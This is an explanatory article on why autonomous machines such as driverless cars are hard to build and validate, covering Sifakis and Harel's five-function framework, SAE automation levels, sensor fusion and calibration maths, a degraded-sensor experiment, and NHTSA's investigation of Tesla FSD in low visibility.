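# What makes autonomous systems hard to build and validate: situation awareness, uncertainty and decision complexity

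## What must a machine do for itself to be autonomous?

An autonomous system is a machine, or a group of machines, that pursues goals in a changing environment without a person to interpret the scene, choose among the goals or plan the moves. The driverless car is the best-known example, but delivery drones, hospital robots and electricity grids that balance their own load raise many of the same engineering problems. Automatic machines such as lifts are much older and often very reliable, but they mostly work in surroundings that engineers have arranged for them, whereas a driverless car has to deal with whatever turns up in the street. Even a valet-parking robot faces some of this unpredictability. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) pointed out in *Autonomics* that a customer could fairly ask whether the robot would notice a child forgotten in the car or a pet asleep underneath, and what it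 would do then.

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, has developed an account of what an autonomous machine must do for itself, partly with David Harel of the Weizmann Institute in Israel. It begins with the *agent*, a machine that senses its environment and acts on it to reach goals. The *environment* is everything the agent senses or affects. For a driverless car, that includes other road users, traffic signals and the vehicle itself, with its speed, brakes and battery. The vehicle is part of the environment because the agent is the driving system, which has to measure its own vehicle's speed much as it measures everyone else's.

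### Five machines compared

*Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) compares five machines, all of which run without a human operator, to show where automation ends. Sifakis presented them side by side in a 2019 lecture, also titled *Autonomous Systems*, and the table here combines the two versions.

| Machine | Environment | Stimuli | Goals | Way of deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A room and a heating device | Temperature, state of the heater | One, fixed | A complete rule, written in advance |
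| Automatic train shuttle | Cars, passengers, equipment | Numbers for the position and speed of the cars, state of the equipment | Many, fixed | Written rules for safety; commands computed during the run for changing load and comfort |
| Chess robot | Board, pieces, opponent | Positions of the pieces, taken from still images | Change during the game | Plans computed during play, with stored knowledge |
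| Soccer robot | Field, ball, goalposts, other players | Positions and speeds of players and ball, taken from moving images | Change during the game | Plans computed under strict time limits, with stored and newly generated knowledge |
| Driverless car | Vehicles, obstacles, road and communication equipment | Positions and motion of vehicles and obstacles, state of signals, from several kinds of sensor | Change during the drive and may conflict | As for the soccer robot, but with traffic rules that are hard to formalise |

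A thermostat switches the heater on at a minimum temperature and off at a maximum. Sifakis calls it automated but not autonomous because its designers specified the whole decision process in advance, for a fixed goal, and because its environment is fully observable and controllable. The stimuli it receives, such as a reading of nineteen degrees, need no interpretation.

The tasks further down the table are hard at different stages. Chess takes a lot of computation, but the position of every piece is known, so only choosing goals and planning are hard. Soccer adds opponents who move while the robot is still deciding. On the road, the number of participants also changes without warning, and the rules are less settled than those of a game.

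On this account, autonomy is an agent's capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in its environment. The minimum requirement has changed slightly. In 2018, Sifakis counted an agent as autonomous if it used at least one of five functions, a definition that includes the chess robot but not the thermostat. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) describe autonomy as the result of all five functions working together, which makes the chess robot a doubtful case and still excludes the thermostat.

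### One turn of the cycle

The five functions run in a repeating cycle. The example of a car approaching a red light, from *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026), shows what each function contributes.

*Perception* turns raw sensor data into statements about objects and their states. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce a large volume of signals, from which the agent must work out that a traffic light ahead is red, how far away it is, and that a child is on the crosswalk. The agent also checks these statements against what it already knows. If perception reports a traffic light when the car is not approaching an intersection, something is wrong, and the agent should discard the data or raise a warning. Engineers usually build perception from neural networks.

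The next function, which Sifakis and Harel call reflection, builds and updates the *environment model*, the agent's picture of its surroundings and of what may happen next. The model holds the position and speed of each object, including the car, and the changes that could follow. The car can choose whether to brake but can't control whether the child walks on or turns back, so the model has to allow for either action by the child.

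In *goal management*, the agent chooses a set of its goals that it can pursue together in the present situation. Sifakis distinguishes two kinds of goal. An *invariant goal* is a condition that must hold at all times, such as not colliding. A *transient goal* is a target that the agent reaches and then sets aside, such as completing a turn. An agent needs both, since a car with only invariant goals could satisfy them by staying parked. At the red light, the agent would choose to keep clear of the child and the car in front, obey the signal, and stop before the line. It would leave reaching the destination for later. When goals conflict, the agent needs some way of ranking them.

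*Planning* finds actions that reach the chosen goals no matter what the environment does within the assumed limits. Here the plan is a smooth deceleration that ends before the line. The agent carries out only the first action of the plan before it observes the environment again.

*Knowledge management* stores, uses and extends the agent's knowledge, which the other functions draw on. It supplies the concept of a traffic light, the rule for a red one, and the maximum speed and acceleration of the type of car in the next lane. It should also deal with gaps in that knowledge. If the stored map is several years old and does not show the junction the agent has reached, the agent should recognise that the map needs an update.

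For safe driving, Sifakis and Harel put the length of a cycle on the order of a tenth of a second. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.4 metres in one cycle. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about seven seconds to stop, so stopping at a red light takes about seventy cycles, and the car checks its surroundings again in each one. A trip may take hundreds of thousands of cycles. Goals therefore have very different time scales. Avoiding a collision takes moments, overtaking or crossing an intersection takes longer, and completing the journey takes longer still. Most goals are unfinished when a cycle ends, so whatever the agent selects in the next cycle has to be compatible with the goals still pending.

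The five functions are best understood as jobs that a human driver used to do, and an engineer does not have to build a separate component for each. The 2019 lecture by Sifakis presents them as independent of any implementation. A single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands would still have to perform all five.

Perception and the environment model together make up *situation awareness*: knowing what is there, what it means and what is likely to follow. The term comes from the study of human operators, in aviation especially. IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, credits the formal definition to a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, whose three levels are these:

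1. perception of the elements in the environment, within a volume of time and space;
2. comprehension of their meaning;
3. projection of their likely future status.

At the crossing, the first level is detecting a red disc and a small moving figure. The second is understanding that the car has to stop and that the figure is a child crossing the road. The third is predicting that the child will be in front of the car in two seconds. Separating the levels is useful because an agent can succeed at one and fail at the next. For example, it may locate a pedestrian to within centimetres and still mispredict where she will walk.

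### Four kinds of difficulty

Sifakis uses the term *autonomic complexity* for the difficulty of building an agent that does all this without human help. Autonomous systems also present the ordinary difficulty of engineering a large system out of many parts, which is a separate problem. Sifakis and Harel divide autonomic complexity into four kinds, based on the functions.

Perception is complex because a machine must interpret a great many stimuli, which may be ambiguous or noisy, quickly enough for the interpretation to be useful.

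The complexity of reflection is the difficulty of building an environment model that is faithful and predicts well. The difficulty arises because the agent can observe and control only part of its environment, and because the environment is uncertain. Things move, loads vary, events come in bursts, components fail and attackers interfere.

Decision-making, the third kind, covers goal management and planning. Goal management is difficult because of the computation needed to find the largest set of compatible goals for a given state while respecting priorities and optimising quantities such as fuel use. The difficulty of planning depends on how complicated the environment model is and on the type of goal, since never violating a constraint is simpler than reaching a target or maintaining a level of performance over time.

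The last kind is the complexity of knowledge management. The agent must use the right stored knowledge when it is needed, such as the properties of an obstacle it has just identified. It must also discover new knowledge, possibly including new concepts or goals, in situations its designers did not foresee.

A driverless car faces all four. The second involves uncertainty, which engineers commonly divide into two kinds. *Reducible* (epistemic) uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data could remove it. *Irreducible* (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from chance or noise, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Suppose the car does not know how often pedestrians at a crossing step out against the signal. Enough hours of observation would establish the rate, but the car would still not know whether the man now at the kerb is about to step out. Sifakis and Harel do not use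 this pair of terms, but they make the related point that poor observability is a source of uncertainty, and that improving it never resolves uncertainty completely.

In the 2018 version of the framework, Sifakis tied uncertainty to the complexity of adaptation. The fifth function was then self-adaptation, by which an agent adjusts its own goals and methods, and he listed five complexities rather than four, counting goal management and planning separately. Harel and colleagues kept self-adaptation as the fifth function in 2019. By 2023, knowledge management had replaced it, and the same sources of uncertainty, from bursts of events to attacks, had moved to the environment model. The later arrangement seems better because the car at the crossing faces uncertainty about the child in every cycle, long before anything happens that would call for new goals.

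In the September 2026 version, Sifakis rearranges the architecture again, separating the World (the external environment) from the Self (the agent's own hardware, software and knowledge). A perception module and a *reactive* module respond to the World and together do most of what the earlier functions did. (Here he uses "situation awareness" only for the predictive part of the reactive module, which is narrower than the usual sense.) A new *proactive* module monitors the agent's own condition. If the battery falls below 15 per cent, for example, this module lists possible remedies, such as charging at station A, charging at station B or returning to base. It then picks the best one that is feasible and permitted and passes it to the reactive module as a transient goal. The 2019 lecture already had a box for self-awareness, but a fault inside the machine can now give rise to a goal. Sifakis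 describes the architecture as a theoretical model and a guide for implementation. It sets out what a complete agent would need but does not show that one can be built.

Sifakis and Harel also use the framework to compare degrees of autonomy along four axes: the complexity of situation awareness, the complexity of decision-making, the absence of human intervention, and the complexity of knowledge management. Pure automation is low on all four, with digital data as input and a person controlling the operation. Autonomy grows as the inputs become ambiguous, as the machine takes over managing goals or a whole mission, as the person intervenes less, and as the machine begins to generate its own concepts and objectives.

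A chart of this kind gives a profile rather than a single score. A chess robot would rate high on decision-making and low on situation awareness, and there is no obvious way to rank it against a warehouse cart with the opposite strengths. In 2018 Sifakis claimed only a partial order, and only among agents with identical goals. This means that one agent can be more autonomous than another, but many pairs can't be ranked.

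### The SAE levels, and the gap between them

The car industry does use a single scale, set by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The current definitions are in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who must bring the car to safety if it cannot go on |
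|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The person | The person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The person, who supervises while the system handles steering and speed | The person |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system, under stated conditions | The person, when the system asks |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, under stated conditions | The system |
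| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, without restriction | The system |

The levels describe roles, so a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. A car's level depends on which feature is engaged, so the same car can operate at level 2 on one street and level 4 on another. Emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment and does not drive on a sustained basis. For the lower levels, *Driving Automation Definitions* offers a useful rule of thumb that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

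The "stated conditions" in the table are the *operational design domain*, the places, weather, speeds and times in which a system is designed to work. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' association, gives the example of a level 3 feature for slow, dense traffic on divided highways. When the traffic clears or the highway is about to end, the feature alerts the driver in time to take over. A snowstorm may also trigger the alert.

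If nobody takes over, or if the system is at level 4 and has no one to ask, the car should seek a *minimal risk condition*, the stable, stopped state for an automated system that cannot continue safely (for a drone, a landed one). How it does this depends on the vehicle. In the examples accompanying *Minimal risk condition*, an entry from BSI, the British standards body, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault moves to the hard shoulder, slows gently and switches on its hazard lights, whereas a low-speed urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar stops at once.

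This definition is weak because J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the failure the system has suffered. An analysis from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) gives the example of a car that hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder. Stopping in a live traffic lane is then the best the system can do, so it qualifies as the minimal risk condition. By the same reasoning, a system that was never able to do anything except stop in its lane would always reach its minimal risk condition. It would therefore count as level 4, and no system would remain at level 3. The analysis proposes separating two terms. The *attainable* condition is what the damaged system can manage, while the *expected* condition is what a working system could manage with the same vehicle on the same road, normally a stop outside the traffic lanes. A broken driveshaft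 lowers the expectation because no driver could reach the shoulder without one, but failed sensors do not. A level 4 system that stops in the lane because its sensors failed has therefore not reached the expected condition, even if it did its best.

Sifakis and Harel see a major gap between levels 2 and 3 of driving automation, although the six numbered levels suggest that the difficulty rises gradually. Up to level 2, the driver is responsible and can switch the assistance on and off at almost any time, but from level 3 the system is responsible for the driving. They argue that driver assistance cannot simply evolve into autonomous driving, because it never had to perform the functions that the driver was performing. They also consider level 3 very risky, because a person who is suddenly asked to intervene needs information and time to understand the situation.

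The objection applies more to the popular reading of the scale than to the scale itself. SAE International encouraged that reading when its early leaflet *Automated Driving* advertised "a step-wise progression through the levels". But the leaflet also divides the levels exactly where Sifakis and Harel do, with the human driver monitoring the road up to level 2 and the system monitoring it from level 3. Because the standard assigns roles, it doesn't specify how much harder each level is to build than the one below. Sifakis and Harel describe level 3 as a driver supervising an autopilot, which is looser than the standard's definition. The standard requires the person to be ready to respond to a request but does not require them to watch the road. These points leave intact the engineering claim that experience with assisted driving is a poor guide to how hard it is to remove the driver.

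They see a second large gap between levels 4 and 5. In their view, most of the complexity of autonomy comes from a lack of confidence in perception and from the unpredictability of the external environment. A level 4 system reduces both by staying inside a limited area, where the car can meet fewer kinds of situation and engineers can install extra equipment to help it see. A level 5 system would have neither advantage.

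## Why is it hard for a machine to know what is around it?

In 2018 Sifakis described perception as interpreting stimuli, removing ambiguity from complex data and working out which information is relevant. These tasks fail for different reasons, and fixing one failure often does not fix another.

A sensor reading is *ambiguous* when it has several possible interpretations. For example, a sharp camera image of a life-size man could show a pedestrian at the kerb or an advertisement on the side of a parked van. Doubling the number of pixels would sharpen the image without resolving the ambiguity. The agent needs a different kind of information, such as the distance to each part of the figure, which would show whether it is flat. Ambiguity can also persist as a car gets closer. The software of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 kept changing its classification of her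 as it approached her.

An *imprecise* reading is blurred, noisy or incomplete. Raindrops smear the image, low sun washes out part of it, and a distant child covers only a few pixels. A better sensor helps here, and so does averaging several readings. Severe imprecision leads to ambiguity, as when a dark smear could be a pedestrian or a signpost.

The agent must also process all the data in time. Six cameras that each produce thirty two-megapixel images a second deliver 360 million pixels a second, or 36 million in each tenth-of-a-second cycle, not counting lidar or radar data. If a program found every object correctly but took a full second to do it, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would move 14 metres before the results were ready. Engineers therefore give up some accuracy for speed, for example by shrinking the images, which removes detail on distant objects.

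Most of those pixels do not matter to the car, and which ones do depends on what it is trying to do. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. It has to slow down if people want to cross, regardless of their number or the colour of their shirts. If the car also wants to save time, the number becomes relevant, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker. Rakow defines a combination of observations, knowledge and beliefs as relevant if the agent could not drop any part of it and still do equally well.

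Designers could use this definition to work out which sensors a planned vehicle needs. But the method starts from a model of the vehicle's world written at design time, so it can't identify relevant facts that the model omits. Rakow leaves that problem to future work. She also points out that an agent often has to act before it has the relevant facts. A car that does not know whether the road ahead is slippery has to keep driving for the moment because it cannot stop instantly.

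### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records colour and texture, so software can use its images to read signs and tell a red light from a green one. The camera doesn't measure distance, so the software has to infer it from size, context and movement. Glare, darkness and dirt on the lens degrade the image.

Lidar measures distance directly by timing the reflections of laser pulses. It produces a sparse cloud of points without colour, in which a distant pedestrian may appear as only a handful of points. Water droplets scatter the pulses, and Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* that fog and heavy rain reduce both the number of returned points and the range. Wrong lidar readings in rain preceded the crashes of two Amazon delivery drones during tests in 2024.

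Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust with much less loss than light does. It measures an object's distance and, from the shift in frequency, how fast the object is approaching or receding. It is weak on angular detail, so a conventional automotive radar may be unable to separate a stopped lorry from the metal sign above it, though newer "4D" radars also measure height. *RAF* (2026), a paper on combining the three sensors in bad weather, describes radar-only methods as strongly resilient to weather.

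Since the sensors fail in different conditions, engineers combine them, a step known as *sensor fusion*. The simplest way is to run a separate detector on each sensor and merge the lists of objects. BEVFusion, the network that Kumar and colleagues studied, merges the data earlier:

1. One neural network extracts features from each camera image. For every pixel it estimates how probable each of a series of distances is, and spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight accordingly.
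2. Another network sorts the lidar points into small boxes of space and extracts features from those.
3. The software adds up each vertical column, which turns both sets of features into maps of the scene from above (BEV stands for bird's-eye view).
4. A last network reads the two maps together and outputs the position, size, heading and speed of each object.

Locating objects accurately depends on knowing exactly where each sensor points. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, the measured position of an object 50 metres away shifts by almost 90 centimetres, enough to put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb.

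### What a detection is worth

Bayes' theorem shows why fusion can bring a large gain. Suppose that on a stretch of road a pedestrian is in the car's path in 1 per cent of cycles. The camera's detector reports a pedestrian in 95 per cent of the cycles when one is there (its hit rate) and in 2 per cent of the cycles when none is (its false alarm rate). The detector has just reported a pedestrian, and the agent must estimate how likely it is that someone is there.

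In 10,000 cycles, 100 contain a pedestrian, and the detector reports 95 of them. The other 9,900 are empty, and it reports a pedestrian in 198 of those. So 95 of its 293 reports are right, about 32 per cent. As a formula:

P(pedestrian | report) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32

Two reports in three are wrong, even though the detector seems good, because the road is empty much more often than it is occupied. This error rate depends heavily on the *prior* probability of a pedestrian, here 1 per cent. Outside a school at closing time the prior might be 20 per cent, and about 92 per cent of the same detector's reports would then be correct.

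A lidar detector with the same two rates, and with errors independent of the camera's, would confirm about 90 of the camera's 95 correct reports but only about 4 of the 198 false ones. When both detectors report a pedestrian, the probability that they are right rises to about 96 per cent.

That jump depends on the two detectors making independent errors. Their errors are not independent if something such as steam from a manhole triggers both, or if both learned from the same badly labelled examples. If the lidar repeats half of the camera's false alarms, about 99 false reports remain alongside the 90 correct ones, and the probability is 48 per cent. If it repeats every report the camera makes, the probability stays at 32 per cent and the second detector adds nothing. For the same reason, ten reports in one second from a single camera provide much less evidence than ten independent ones, because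 the poster on the van is still there in the next image.

Correlated misses are more dangerous than correlated false alarms. Two detectors that each miss 5 per cent of pedestrians will both miss about one pedestrian in 400 if their errors are independent, but one in 20 if whatever hides a pedestrian from one detector also hides her from the other.

Even if the detectors' errors are independent, someone has to decide what the car does when they disagree. If it brakes whenever either detector reports a pedestrian, it misses very few people but brakes unnecessarily in about 4 per cent of cycles with no pedestrian present. If it brakes only when both report one, it has almost no false alarms but fails to brake for nearly 10 per cent of pedestrians.

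An agent that uses Bayes' theorem avoids a fixed rule of this kind, but it has to know the condition of its sensors. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar does not, the rates above give a probability of about 2 per cent that someone is there, and the agent might reasonably drive on. But if fog has cut the lidar's hit rate to 20 per cent, the lack of a lidar detection is only weak evidence that no one is there, and the correct probability is about 28 per cent. An agent unaware of the fog would still calculate 2 per cent and dismiss a pedestrian that its camera had detected.

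### Confidence scores and unfamiliar objects

The calculation took the hit and false alarm rates as known. In practice, a neural network attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each object it reports, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.98 means a 98 per cent chance of being right. Even after a network classifies almost all of its training images correctly, further training can lower the error measure by pushing the scores closer to 1, so the network tends to become overconfident.

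The proportion of training images that contain a pedestrian may also differ from the proportion on the road. If half of the training images contain one, the detector in the example is right 98 per cent of the time when it reports a pedestrian in the training set, and a network could learn to give such reports a score of 0.98. On the road, where pedestrians are in the way in 1 per cent of cycles, the same report is right 32 per cent of the time.

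A network is *calibrated* if its scores match how often its predictions are correct, so that nine in ten predictions with a score of 0.9 are right. Engineers measure this by grouping predictions by score and comparing the average score in each group with the share of correct predictions. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by group size. If 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average score of 0.95 but are right 85 per cent of the time, and the other 400 have an average score of 0.70 and are right 70 per cent of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

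Engineers can often correct much of the overconfidence after training. One common method divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into scores, using the constant that gives the best fit on images not used in training. The correction works for scenes that resemble those images, but a network calibrated on clear days may be badly overconfident in fog. The usual measure of calibration also leaves out any pedestrian the network fails to detect, because there is no score to include in the average.

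Networks also have trouble with kinds of objects that were not in their training data. A classifier whose only categories are car, cyclist and pedestrian will typically divide its total score among those three, even when the object is a sofa that has fallen off a truck, and it may well give one of them a high score. Engineers therefore add a second score that measures how unfamiliar the object is, for instance by how far the network's internal features for it lie from those of the training examples.

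Testers evaluate such a score on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar objects. One measure, the *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar object gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Another measure is the share of familiar objects that raise a false alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Rarity matters, as it did for the pedestrian. If one object in 10,000 is unfamiliar and 5 per cent of familiar objects raise a false alarm, the car gets more than 500 false alarms for each genuine one. The results also depend on which unfamiliar objects the testers thought to include.

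### An experiment with degraded sensors

Kumar and colleagues measured how much worse BEVFusion performs when one of its sensors degrades. They used nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Because nuScenes has too little severe fog, rain or dirt for a controlled test, they simulated the damage. For the cameras, they took patterns of dirt from another data set and blurred the parts of each image that the dirt would cover. For the lidar, they deleted points at random, up to 90 per cent of them in the examples they illustrate. They did not retrain the network, so the scores measure how well it performs under damage it was not trained for.

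The scores are *mean average precision*, a standard measure from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it reports ones that aren't there. It is not the percentage of objects found.

| Input to the network | Undamaged | Damaged | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras alone, moderately obscured | 35.6 | 20.9 | 41% |
| Lidar alone, heavy loss of points | 64.7 | 34.1 | 47% |
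| Both, with the cameras obscured | 68.5 | 65.7 | 4% |
| Both, with the lidar degraded | 68.5 | 50.1 | 27% |

Fusion helped in both cases. Even with the lidar degraded, the combined system scored well above the 35.6 that undamaged cameras reached alone. But the network relied much more on the lidar than on the cameras. Obscuring the cameras hardly changed the score, whereas degrading the lidar lowered it by more than a quarter. Having two kinds of sensor therefore provided less redundancy than one might expect. The lidar-only version lost most at long range, where a fast car needs the most warning.

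Deleting points at random simulates fog only crudely, because it thins out the whole scene evenly, while real fog removes distant points first and can add false ones close to the sensor. The fused scores in the table also come from runs in which only one of the two sensors was damaged. A fog bank would degrade both, so their errors would be correlated and the Bayesian gain would shrink. BEVFusion dates from 2022, so the scores are a guide to how such a network fails, not to how well the best systems of 2026 perform.

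Later designs are meant to adjust to the conditions. *RAF* describes one that varies how much radar information it uses based on cues about the weather, and another that adds near-infrared cameras. It also says that none of the earlier methods that combine cameras, lidar and radar deals with weather that blocks only parts of the camera image, as drops on a lens do.

### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor?

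Tesla is the best-known company to have chosen to rely on cameras alone. In mid-2021 it began to drop radar from its driver assistance, and the system it now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses only cameras and requires a driver to supervise it. In Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, is quoted as saying that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than signal. He also argued that because humans drive with eyes and a biological neural network, cameras and an artificial neural network are the way to a general solution. Jalopnik replies that a machine with access to radar has no reason to limit itself to human senses, especially in conditions that blind a camera.

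Musk's point about noise has some merit. An extra sensor can't make an ideal agent's decisions worse on average, since the agent can always give it little weight, but a real agent may weigh it wrongly. If it relies on a radar that misidentifies an overhead sign as a stopped lorry, the car brakes unnecessarily. The experiment with BEVFusion showed how heavily a network can depend on one sensor. The comparison with human drivers is less convincing. It shows that vision can be enough to drive as well as people do, but people also slow down when they can't see, which requires noticing that they can't.

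The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system can recognise when its cameras are impaired. Tesla's cars have a "degradation detection" system, which should detect the effects of glare, fog or dust on the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closes a preliminary evaluation that began in October 2024, and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

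Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency suspects that it doesn't know of every crash, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*), though a recall does not always follow. In July the agency sent Tesla 24 questions (NHTSA, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*). It asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognize that its view is obscured and then to alert the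 driver. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

Several of NHTSA's questions concern the same trade-off as in the pedestrian detector. A degradation detector with a low threshold will warn the driver or slow the car in harmless haze, while one with a high threshold will warn too late. NHTSA wants to know how many alarms were correct, how many were false, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced the false ones.

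In the letter, the agency also demands everything connected with a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* warns that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. Tesla's answer to this request was due in August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for this and seven other answers to September 23.

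It is unclear how much the investigation counts against camera-only designs. The defect that NHTSA alleges is a failure to notice poor visibility and warn the driver, which a company could in principle fix without adding radar. But radar is good at tracking a vehicle ahead in fog or dust, so its absence may have contributed to crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle in front. Nobody can yet measure that contribution, because there are no figures for the distance driven in similar conditions and no comparison group of otherwise identical cars with radar. More recent crashes do not provide this evidence. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, and its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators have not confirmed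 that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

The evidence in Tesla's favor is also incomplete. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving gets latest bit of scrutiny from NHTSA* (2026) cites drivers' examples of FSD coping with heavy rain and snow-covered roads. It also reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved the system in April 2026 and that Denmark became the fourth European country to accept it that June. The successful drives show that the cameras can cope with bad weather, but not how often they fail. The approvals are for a supervised system, in which the driver is expected to make up for what the cameras miss.

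In November 2026 Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD, which has a new vision network. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the network improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. If that held in fog and glare, it would be strong evidence for using cameras alone. But Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* notes that Tesla has not disclosed how it arrived at the figure.

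According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3. Nobody in a Cybercab can respond to an alert, however early it comes, so the car has to detect on its own when it can no longer see well enough and then reach a minimal risk condition.

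## What can the machine not predict, and why do rare events matter so much?

Even a driverless car that perfectly measured the position and speed of everything in its line of sight could not reliably predict whether a woman standing at the kerb will cross. Her position and speed are the same whether she is about to cross or is waiting for a friend, and she may not have decided yet. So better observation never removes uncertainty completely, as Sifakis pointed out in 2018.

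Observation helps. If the woman turns her head towards the traffic, the car might reasonably put the chance that she will cross at 40 per cent instead of 5. But no sensor can make the car certain either way before she moves, and by then it may have only a second to respond.

Sifakis contrasts the road with chess, where he sees no uncertainty because the robot can observe the whole board. The robot doesn't know what its opponent will do next, but the rules allow only a few dozen moves in a typical position, so it can list them all. The woman at the kerb, however, can walk, run, stop halfway or turn back, at any moment and in any direction.

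### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some hazards are hidden from a car's sensors. For example, a child might step out from behind a row of parked vans 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. If the car reacted in half a second and braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it would need about 21 metres to stop and would hit the child at about 40 kilometres an hour. A better sensor in the same place would not help, because the vans would still block its view. At 30 kilometres an hour, the car would need only about 9 metres and would stop in time.

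Drones have a similar problem with wind. A drone detects a gust mainly by its own movement, after the gust has arrived. If the gust accelerates it sideways at 3 metres per second squared and the controller takes half a second to respond, the drone has already moved nearly 40 centimetres.

Traffic can also change abruptly. A street that is quiet at 9:50 p.m. may fill with several thousand people at 10:00, when a concert ends. Even an accurate hourly average of pedestrians is of little use for predicting how many people a car will encounter there at 10:05.

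Component failures are easier to describe statistically. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains that engineers give each component a function F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that its time to failure T is no longer than t. If a car has 100 parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours on average, something in the car fails about every 1,000 hours. A fleet of 3,000 such cars, each running ten hours a day, has about 30 failures a day. The operator can plan its repair staff around that number without knowing which cars will fail. More records would make the estimated rate more precise but would not reveal when a particular part will fail, so this uncertainty is irreducible. The kind of failure also matters, because a sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong readings is harder to notice than one that goes dead.

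Past rates are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker chooses the time and place. Pinto notes that an attacker can tamper with a sensor directly or push the surroundings outside the limits the system was designed for. Satellite navigation is an obvious target, because its signals are so weak at ground level that a small transmitter can drown them out (*jamming*) or imitate them (*spoofing*). A spoofed receiver may report a false position with no sign of trouble. Jamming is easier to detect, and a drone can then fall back on its accelerometers, but an error of only 0.05 metres per second squared in their readings puts its estimated position 90 metres off after a minute.

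Conventional control systems face many of these hazards, and engineers have dealt with them well. Pinto attributes the extra difficulty of autonomous systems to how much they must assess. A conventional controller works within stated limits on a few physical variables, and people assess everything else. When the machine takes over that assessment, its designers can no longer set firm limits on the environment or the goals. The machine must also plan much further ahead than a simple controller, and predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

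### Forecasting several futures

Motion-forecasting software makes several predictions because a single one will often be wrong. A neural network uses each road user's recent movement and a map of lanes and crossings to produce a handful of possible paths, each with a probability. For a cyclist approaching a junction, the output might be 70 per cent for straight on, 25 per cent for a right turn and 5 per cent for a left turn. A car that planned only for the most likely path would then be unprepared 30 per cent of the time.

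Researchers test these networks on recorded traffic. Argoverse 2, a widely used public data set, supplies five seconds of movement and asks for up to six paths covering the next six seconds. The usual scores compare those paths with what the road user really did:

- The *minimum final displacement error* is the distance from the real end point to the nearest predicted one.
- The *minimum average displacement error* is the average distance between the real path and the best predicted path, taken over the whole period.
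- The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which no predicted end point falls within 2 metres of the real one.

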